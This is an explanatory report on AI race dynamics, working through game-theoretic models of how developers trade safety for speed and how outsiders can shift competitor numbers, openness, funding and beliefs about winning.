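# Ways to shape an AI race toward safety: participant numbers, openness, funding and framing

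## What an AI race is and who can influence it from outside

An AI race is a competition to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first, in which each competitor can move faster by taking less care. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI and Google, or states, chiefly the United States and China. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats the most capable people at nearly every mental task. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing to AGI more narrowly, as making decisions about AI mainly in order to get there before others.

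Outsiders are people and organizations that do not build frontier AI (the most capable current models) but can change the conditions under which others build it. The main conditions they can change, or levers, are the number of competitors, what competitors know about and share with one another, their money and computing power, and what they believe winning is worth.

Taking more care slows a developer down because safety and speed draw on the same resources. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that a chip used to serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer is not available for the other two uses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race would probably leave less time for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend),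 encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals to work together on safety.

Slowing development does not always make it safer, though. Alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, and may need them as assistants. In Gan's model, a slower developer also reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the dangers of the systems it already has. Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

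### Why both sides may cut safety

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the American research organisation RAND, simplifies the race to two countries that each choose a speed once, without knowing the other's choice. A country at the baseline speed has room to manage risk, while one that accelerates gives risk less attention. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the chance for the country at baseline speed falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

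Suppose that A is 12, B is 2, x is 0.2 and c is 1. Two careful countries each expect 7, the average of 12 and 2. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 9, and its careful rival expects 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 3. If both accelerate, the odds are even again, but each loses c and so expects 7 − 1 = 6. In the table, Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Country 2 takes care | Country 2 cuts safety |
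|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 takes care** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Country 1 cuts safety** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Country 1 does better by cutting safety whatever Country 2 does, since 9 beats 7 and 6 beats 3. The same is true for Country 2. Both therefore cut safety and get 6, although both would get 7 if neither did. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. A country that returned to caution alone would drop from 6 to 3. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each gain by betraying the other.

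The result depends on the numbers. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the country does better by accelerating as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. Here the gain is 3 and c is 1. If c rises to 4, a country that accelerates alone expects only 6 and its careful rival expects 0, while two countries that both accelerate expect 3 each. A country now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Both being careful and both accelerating are therefore Nash equilibria. The countries face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

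Analysts disagree about which game describes AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the answer depends on whether the chance of disaster exceeds a certain cut-off. Let W be the gain from winning with the AI under control, D the loss from a disaster and q the chance that the winner loses control, with a world in which nobody builds valued at zero. If the rival holds back, building is better than also holding back only if (1 − q)W is larger than qD. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10 percent. Above it, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing. The essay adds that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, have both publicly given probabilities of 10 percent or more. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning far more highly, for example as an escape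 from ageing and death, which would raise the cut-off.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar division in a race between two companies. When the danger is low relative to the profits from better technology, a company keeps racing regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the second situation in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused.

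Players can miss the dilemma when danger builds up slowly. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round, and two unsafe players earn more per round (2 each) than two safe ones (1 each). Over the whole race, however, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk, which comes to less than 59 once that risk passes about 13 percent.

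Competitors also revise their plans as they go. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries then collect a smaller interim return. If each country keeps to one speed until AGI arrives, the payoffs in the table make joint care stable when a careful country's interim return exceeds a lone accelerator's by more than 2(1 − p)/p. The required margin is about 0.22 at p = 0.9 and 2 at p = 0.5. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain when the competitors think AGI may be close.

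### The prize and the shared danger

A contest is winner-takes-all when the first to finish gets nearly all the gains. In the RAND game, this means a wide gap between A and B. If the runner-up received 9 instead of 2, accelerating alone would add only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in expected winnings, which is less than the cost of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

In models of this kind, a disaster is an accident or loss of control that destroys the value of the AI, usually for every competitor. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any leading lab wipes out every lab's stake. The prospect of a shared loss can restrain even selfish competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing at full speed is no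 longer an equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium instead, in which the firms advance more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

This restraint is incomplete because a competitor bears only part of the danger it creates. The part that falls on others, which the competitor ignores when choosing its speed, is the hazard externality. In the payoff table, when Country 1 alone switches from care to haste, its own payoff rises by 2 and Country 2's falls by 4. Country 2 loses 3 of those 4 because its chance of winning has dropped, and the remaining 1 is the hazard externality, lost because the world has become more dangerous.

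In Gan's model, each of three equal labs takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds, and with more labs each would neglect a larger share. Gan compares this race with a common rule that limits every lab at once. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly. These figures are not a forecast, because several of the inputs are judgements from a published scenario. The slower pace may still be too fast for everyone else, since the rule leaves out losses to people with no stake in a lab.

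### Companies, states and the finish line

Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Companies compete for commercial leadership, and a government can set rules for all the companies in its territory. States compete for security as well as wealth, and no authority stands above them. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but is much less effective between countries.

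The main fear in a race between states is that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate all the others. That fear creates its own dangers, including preventive war and pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Races between states and races between companies also reinforce each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some AI rules by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

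Some analysts doubt that the competitors are all pursuing the same goal, or that the race has a single endpoint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clear goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal, but they question whether AGI would provide one, and in 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that Beijing still invests in innovation but wants other countries to adopt Chinese systems that are cheap, exportable and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model.

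Rendall and colleagues likewise see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If these analysts are right, a payoff table with one prize describes the contest between American companies better than the contest between the two states. It could come to describe both, since Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race gains acceptance.

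### The race in December 2026

According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, largely make up the frontier, while China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, and is a major force in open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. Models now improve a lot in that time, and the average gap on the index was about the size of the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, as Barry found in *Open-weight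 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably the early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own development. New competitors can also appear quickly. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

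### Outsiders and their means

Each lever corresponds to a feature of the payoff table. The number of competitors is the number of players. Openness determines whether a player can see the other's choice and whether it can use what the other has learned. Money and computing power affect each player's chance of coming first. Beliefs about winning determine the values of A, B and c, because competitors act on the payoffs they expect.

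| Outsider | What it can do | Levers within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Approve or block mergers, control exports, fund research, require disclosure, set safety rules, negotiate treaties | All four |
| Funders | Choose which developers get capital, attach safety conditions, pay for safety research | Funding, numbers |
| Chip suppliers | Decide how many chips to sell, to whom and at what price | Funding, numbers |
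| Researchers | Publish safety methods, test models, estimate the danger | Openness, beliefs |
| Standards bodies | Write common tests and reporting formats | Openness |
| Press and campaigners | Uncover what developers are doing, dispute what winning would bring | Openness, beliefs |

Governments have the widest reach, but they are outsiders only when the race is between companies, since they compete in a race between states. Abraham and colleagues describe how successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to promote domestic innovation and keep technology from rivals. Governments can also press for safety directly. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to adopt safety controls and undergo audits. The accord sets no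 penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to lower risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

Chip suppliers and funders influence the race by changing what competitors can afford. A supplier's influence lasts only while buyers have no alternative, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Some suppliers are also not clearly outsiders. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to other developers but also builds its own models. Funders can support safety without favouring one developer by paying for research that every developer can use.

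Researchers and standards bodies cannot compel anyone, so their influence depends on who takes up their work. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. A shared test has more influence once a law or contract refers to it.

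Research can also change what competitors believe. In the RAND game, if both players believe that c is large, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues argue that belief alone is not enough, because each country would still need a way to check that the other was holding back.

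Journalists and campaigners can supply some of that information by reporting what developers do out of public view. They also influence what competitors think the race is for, through commentary like Osaji's and appeals like the 2026 open letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 computer scientists signed.

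## A simple model of the race, worked through

The RAND game allows only two players and two choices, care or haste. An older model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams with unequal skill, and each team decides how much safety to sacrifice. The paper first came out as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Several later models of AI races borrow its rules, so its assumptions affect their results too.

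### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill, money and other resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the danger, because the other teams never finish.

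Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely and independent of the other teams' values. Safety can shift a score by at most 1, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to safety. If µ is 0.1, the teams barely differ in capability, and a small cut in safety can change the ranking. If µ is 10, most gaps in capability between two teams are too wide for any cut in safety to close.

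A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win. For a given safety level s, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more than losing.

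A team with no rivals would choose complete safety. Rivals give it a reason to reduce safety, but seldom to zero, since a team that wins at s = 0 is certain to cause a disaster. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that a team will often accept a lower chance of winning if the world is then more likely to turn out well when it does win. How far the teams reduce safety depends on what they know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three cases.

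### When no team knows any capability

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they are all in the same position, so they choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. It then overtakes any rival whose score was less than ε higher. The chance that this turns a defeat into a victory is ε/µ, regardless of the number of teams. With more rivals, it is more likely that one is just ahead but less likely that overtaking that rival is enough to win, and the two effects cancel. Since a victory adds es, the expected gain is ε × es/µ.

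The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Extra teams raise the danger because each team wins less often and so gives less weight to the harm its own AI might do. The chance of disaster here depends only on the ratio µ/(en), so halving the enmity, halving the number of teams and doubling the importance of capability each have the same effect.

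### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability c can adjust its safety level s to match. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so s = kc for some k below 1. Stronger teams then still have higher scores, so a team with capability c wins if all its n − 1 rivals are weaker. The probability of this, P, is (c/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Since each rival's score is (1 − k) times its capability, a cut of ε lets the team beat rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. P grows with capability at the rate (n − 1)P/c, so the cut raises the chance of winning by ε(n − 1)P/(c(1 − k)). Winning adds es, which equals ekc. The expected gain is therefore εek(n − 1)P/(1 − k), and the expected loss is εP. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling ε and P gives ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)).

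Let K = 1 + e(n − 1). A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/K, or complete safety if c is K or more. With two teams and e = 1, K is 2, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses s = 0.4.

The winner is the team with the highest capability, which averages nµ/(n + 1). With two teams and µ = 1, that average is 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 5/6, but K is now 5, so safety averages 1/6 and the chance of disaster is 83 percent.

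### When every team knows every capability

With full knowledge, the key quantity is the lead Δ, the gap in capability between the strongest team and the second strongest. The strongest team wins, but it may have to give up some safety to stay ahead.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up is weaker by Δ, so it can win only by setting its safety just below s − Δ. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), the winner's payoff is its own safety level, and each loser's payoff is 1 − e times the winner's. The runner-up therefore gets almost s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by losing. s − Δ equals (1 − e)s when es = Δ, or s = Δ/e.

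With an enmity e of 0.5 and a lead Δ of 0.2, Δ/e is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can win only by going down to 0.2, which is worth 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win at just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.3, it would still win but run a needless risk. The leader therefore chooses 0.4. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

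The leader cannot take more care after deterring the runner-up, because the runner-up stays right behind. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student's draft that reuses this race in a model of economic growth, makes this explicit by adding a rule that the stronger team wins ties. In equilibrium, the runner-up matches the leader's score exactly. In the example, the runner-up's safety level is 0.2, and the leader would lose if it raised its own above 0.4.

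With n teams, the lead averages µ/(n + 1). When e = 1 and µ = 1, that is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, so the chance of disaster is again 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. When e = 1, the two kinds of knowledge are equally dangerous for any µ up to 1.

### The chance of disaster

The formulas below average the danger over all the capabilities the teams might have. When µ is small, no winner reaches complete safety, and the average capability or average lead is enough to calculate the risk. When µ is larger, some winners reach complete safety, which makes the formulas longer.

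| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | c/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K), if µ < K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For particular settings, these formulas give the following chances of disaster, in percent.

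| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 27 |

In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so cutting safety adds danger without changing the winner. With two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge, each team expects 0.25. Each could expect 0.5 if both were completely safe, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, neither team can bring about that outcome alone.

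In every setting of the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there. That view is harder to maintain in 2026, when Epoch AI can measure the gaps between developers in months.

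### Where the usual effects reverse

When teams know nothing about capabilities, or know every team's capability, adding teams always increases the danger unless the risk is already zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the danger. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 2, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 44 to 19 percent. With µ = 4, the same change raises it from 4.0 to 4.7 percent.

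This is because only teams with a capability below K cut their safety, and K is 3 with five teams but 1.5 with two. At µ = 2, all five teams are below 3, so the winner always cuts safety, whereas with two teams a winner above 1.5 takes full precautions. At µ = 4, the winner cuts safety only if every team is below K, which happens in 24 percent of races with five teams and 14 percent with two. But when all five are below K, the strongest is usually close to it and gives up little safety, so its AI causes a disaster one time in six. When both of two teams are below K, the stronger is typically proportionally further below it, and its AI causes a disaster one time in three. The overall risk of disaster at µ = 4 is therefore about 4 percent with five teams and 5 percent with two.

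Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal more briefly, saying that a low-capability winner becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. At this level of enmity, two teams become more dangerous than five once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already near 5 percent. Beyond that point, the difference stays below two percentage points. Merging five teams into two would therefore raise the risk far less in this range than it would lower it at µ = 2.

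Knowing rivals' capabilities can also either raise or lower the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both capabilities are public. At µ = 4, the chance is higher when capabilities are public, at 12 percent compared with 4.7 percent when each team knows only its own.

A team that cannot see its rivals has to guard against a close competitor even when the real runner-up is far behind. When µ is small, every team is weak enough that guarding against one is worth a large cut in safety. Low enmity helps only a little, because however low it is, a team below its threshold never chooses an s higher than its own capability. A leader that can see its lead gives up only as much safety as it must to keep the runner-up from overtaking, which is not much when enmity is low. Public knowledge is safer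 than private knowledge whenever µ ≤ e < 1.

When µ is large, strong teams that know only their own capability usually choose complete safety. The race is then dangerous only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are close will still push each other into taking risks, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

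### What the authors recommended

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

They also recommend reducing enmity, which lowers the risk of disaster unless that risk is already zero. With two teams and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, from 67 to 56 percent if each knows only its own, and from 67 to 42 percent if each knows everyone's. They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, and pursuing joint projects and common aims. Friendlier teams could also agree to maintain more safety than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

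How much capability matters depends mostly on the technology, so outsiders have less influence over it. According to the paper, they can at best steer research toward technical paths where taking risks brings little advantage.

The advice on information is more tentative. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know about their capabilities when µ and enmity are low and to keep it private otherwise, but they warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference page, adds that the paper itself could have this effect, because if the teams all learned that ignorance is safer, they might become more secretive and find it harder to trust one another.

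The abstract of the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016, *AI and Society*) adds that the results point the way to safer development only if they hold in more realistic models.

### How well the assumptions hold

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on Bostrom's book for *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

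The model simplifies the race by having each team choose its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which teams keep cutting safety a little as the others do the same, but they calculate only where the process ends. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model therefore leaves out what competitors can observe and how they might coordinate over time. In their own model, unlike the 2013 one, a firm that considers stopping knows that its rival will see it stop and may then stop too. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* responded to their opponent's behaviour and to their own position in the race, although this finding came from exploratory rather than preplanned analyses.

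In *AI arms race*, a 2017 forum thread that Armstrong started about the paper, a commenter argued that a lab's safety effort may change radically over time, and could rise sharply if the lab's leaders came to believe that their current work might threaten humanity's survival. The commenter therefore doubted that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress, but treated knowledge of rivals as a separate matter. The objection is serious because a team in the model learns only how likely it is to win. In practice, a team that learned it was progressing rapidly could also change its view of the danger.

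Others in the thread questioned the single finish line, because companies already profit from having the best AI at each stage and so want to be ahead for most of the race, not only at its end. Someone else asked whether anything in the model was specific to AI, since bioengineering or a superweapon would fit the same payoffs. Someone replied that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad. The discussion ended with a concession that the model fits many problems and a suspicion that AI fits it more naturally than most. Armstrong and colleagues had already said that the model could apply to other technology races.

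One reader responded to the advice to merge by writing that, if fewer teams are safer, people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most AI researchers and buy up the smaller groups. The reader added that a larger team would be more capable and so would lose less by investing in safety. The formulas leave out this gain in capability. A merger lowers n, but the merged team's capability is still a random number from the same range as every other team's. If merging also gave the new team a longer lead, the benefit could be larger than the table shows.

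The assumption that all teams feel the same enmity also matters. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) lets competitors value victory differently and makes the danger depend on the least careful one. A more careful competitor can then lower its care to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. In any equilibrium where nobody randomizes, all competitors are equally careless, and the one that most wants to win determines how careless they can be. If Polborn is right, building trust among the friendlier teams will do little unless it also reaches the most reckless one.

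Polborn's model also gives every developer some product to compete with, and any of them, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. This changes how the number of competitors affects the risk, and two can be the worst case. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model leaves out the danger from losing teams, which probably makes its risk estimates too low. But it also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin, which probably makes them too high. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

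The disaster harms every team equally. Bova and colleagues note that it need not end humanity to do so. An accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also wipe out every firm's gains.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that competition would drive safety very low. In an unpublished note, *AI races*, he argues that all the labs would have better options, such as choosing at random who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. The model's payoffs support part of this argument. If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 drew lots and the winner built its AI with complete safety, each team would expect 0.5, twice what it expects from racing without knowledge. But the loser would be tempted to build anyway, so the agreement would need enforcement.

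Finally, in the model, more safety always means slower development. Brundage questioned whether that is generally true. Customers may reward ethical companies, and AI designed to work closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. A member of the reading group answered that such cases should not change anyone's priorities, because outsiders can do the most good where incentives discourage safety. That is a reason to study cases where safety and speed conflict, but it doesn't show how common they are.

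## Changing the number of competitors

Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers between developers in 2013, and outsiders can reduce or increase the number of competitors in several ways. Competition authorities can allow or block a merger. Chip suppliers and export controls can deny a company the computing power it needs to enter the race. A licensing law would let a regulator decide who may train the largest models. Governments can also bring developers together in a joint project or found a public developer. Investors add a competitor when they back a serious new company.

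These measures affect the chips and researchers behind each competitor differently. A merger puts the same resources under one management, an export ban takes some out of the race, and a new public laboratory may bring in more. In one economic model from 2026, firms share a fixed stock of resources, however many firms there are, while in another from the same year each new lab has its own.

### Dividing a fixed pool

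In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Adding competitors makes speed more attractive because each firm has more to win from its rivals. Under the simplest rule for such a contest, a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals is certain to be first, so more speed only brings the date forward. One of two equal firms has a one-half chance of being first and can try to win the other half, while one of five has a one-fifth chance and can try to win the other four-fifths.

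In the model, firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well take part and hope to win.

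An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and AGI ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because building it has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If a rival is certain to build it, a firm that stays out expects −60. If joining gives the firm an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk of disaster, it expects 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, so it joins.

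The 60 appears on both sides of that comparison, so a worse disaster would not keep the firm out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same cancellation for when competitors deploy AGI. The disaster is part of every competitor's payoff, so its size does not affect the decision. The cancellation is complete only if a firm's own actions add no danger; otherwise, the firm still has some reason to hold back.

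Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation improves welfare in some environments. Its value depends partly on how the remaining firms' resources change, because giving each firm more can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dziuda suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

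### How much danger a month of delay must remove

In Gan's model, an extra lab brings its own computing power. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, always gives 5 percent to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Gan then calculates a hurdle, which is how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of disaster over the period the model covers. A cumulative hazard of H gives a chance of disaster of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent.

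In a race between N equal labs, each lab has a business worth B, which survives unless there is a disaster, and the winner also gets a prize Π. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain is π = Π/(Π + NB).

A lab that arrives a month later loses a fraction r of its payoff because later money is worth less, and it is also less likely to win. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e to the power κ, so κ measures how much arriving early helps. When the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a small delay lowers that probability by κ(N − 1)/N² per month. Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N per month.

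The lab weighs these losses against the reduction in danger from slower research. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every lab waited a month. One lab accounts for 1/N of the danger, so waiting alone removes only V/N. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle, or minimum V, of Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a rule that makes every lab wait, the hurdle is only r, because all the labs are delayed equally and nobody's odds change.

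Adding a lab raises both terms. The first grows because each lab takes account of a smaller share of the danger. In the second term, π falls because the new lab's business adds to the total, but the increase in N − 1 outweighs that fall. With Π = 3B, π falls from 0.6 with two labs to 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four, while (N − 1)π rises from 0.6 to 1 to 1.29. The table uses Gan's values of 0.25 percent a month for r and 0.075 for κ.

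| Labs | Nr (% a month) | κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of the race (months) | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

In this calibration, a month's delay removes more danger when the labs are going faster, so they speed up until the danger it removes equals the hurdle. Four labs never reach that point, stopping at 95 percent because safety takes the other 5 percent and leaves nothing for customers. Adding a fifth lab doesn't change any of the last three columns.

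The figures in the row for three labs are mostly inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that three racing labs put half their computing power into research and sets κ so that they do. The discount rate, the prize's share of one half and the doubling of computing power every six months are also assumptions. The model adds an estimate of the difference one more or one fewer lab would make, provided that κ stays the same when the number changes. The assumed prize matters at least as much as the number of labs. If its share were a quarter, with κ unchanged, three labs would run a 49 percent risk, which is lower than the table's figure for two labs.

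### When each new lab brings its own danger

The table holds the industry's danger constant at any given research share, so adding a fourth lab divides the same danger among more labs. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, in which each lab adds a fixed danger equal to a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle is then 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, which is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each added lab therefore makes the others a little more willing to wait. Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because the danger from the new lab outweighs the extra caution.

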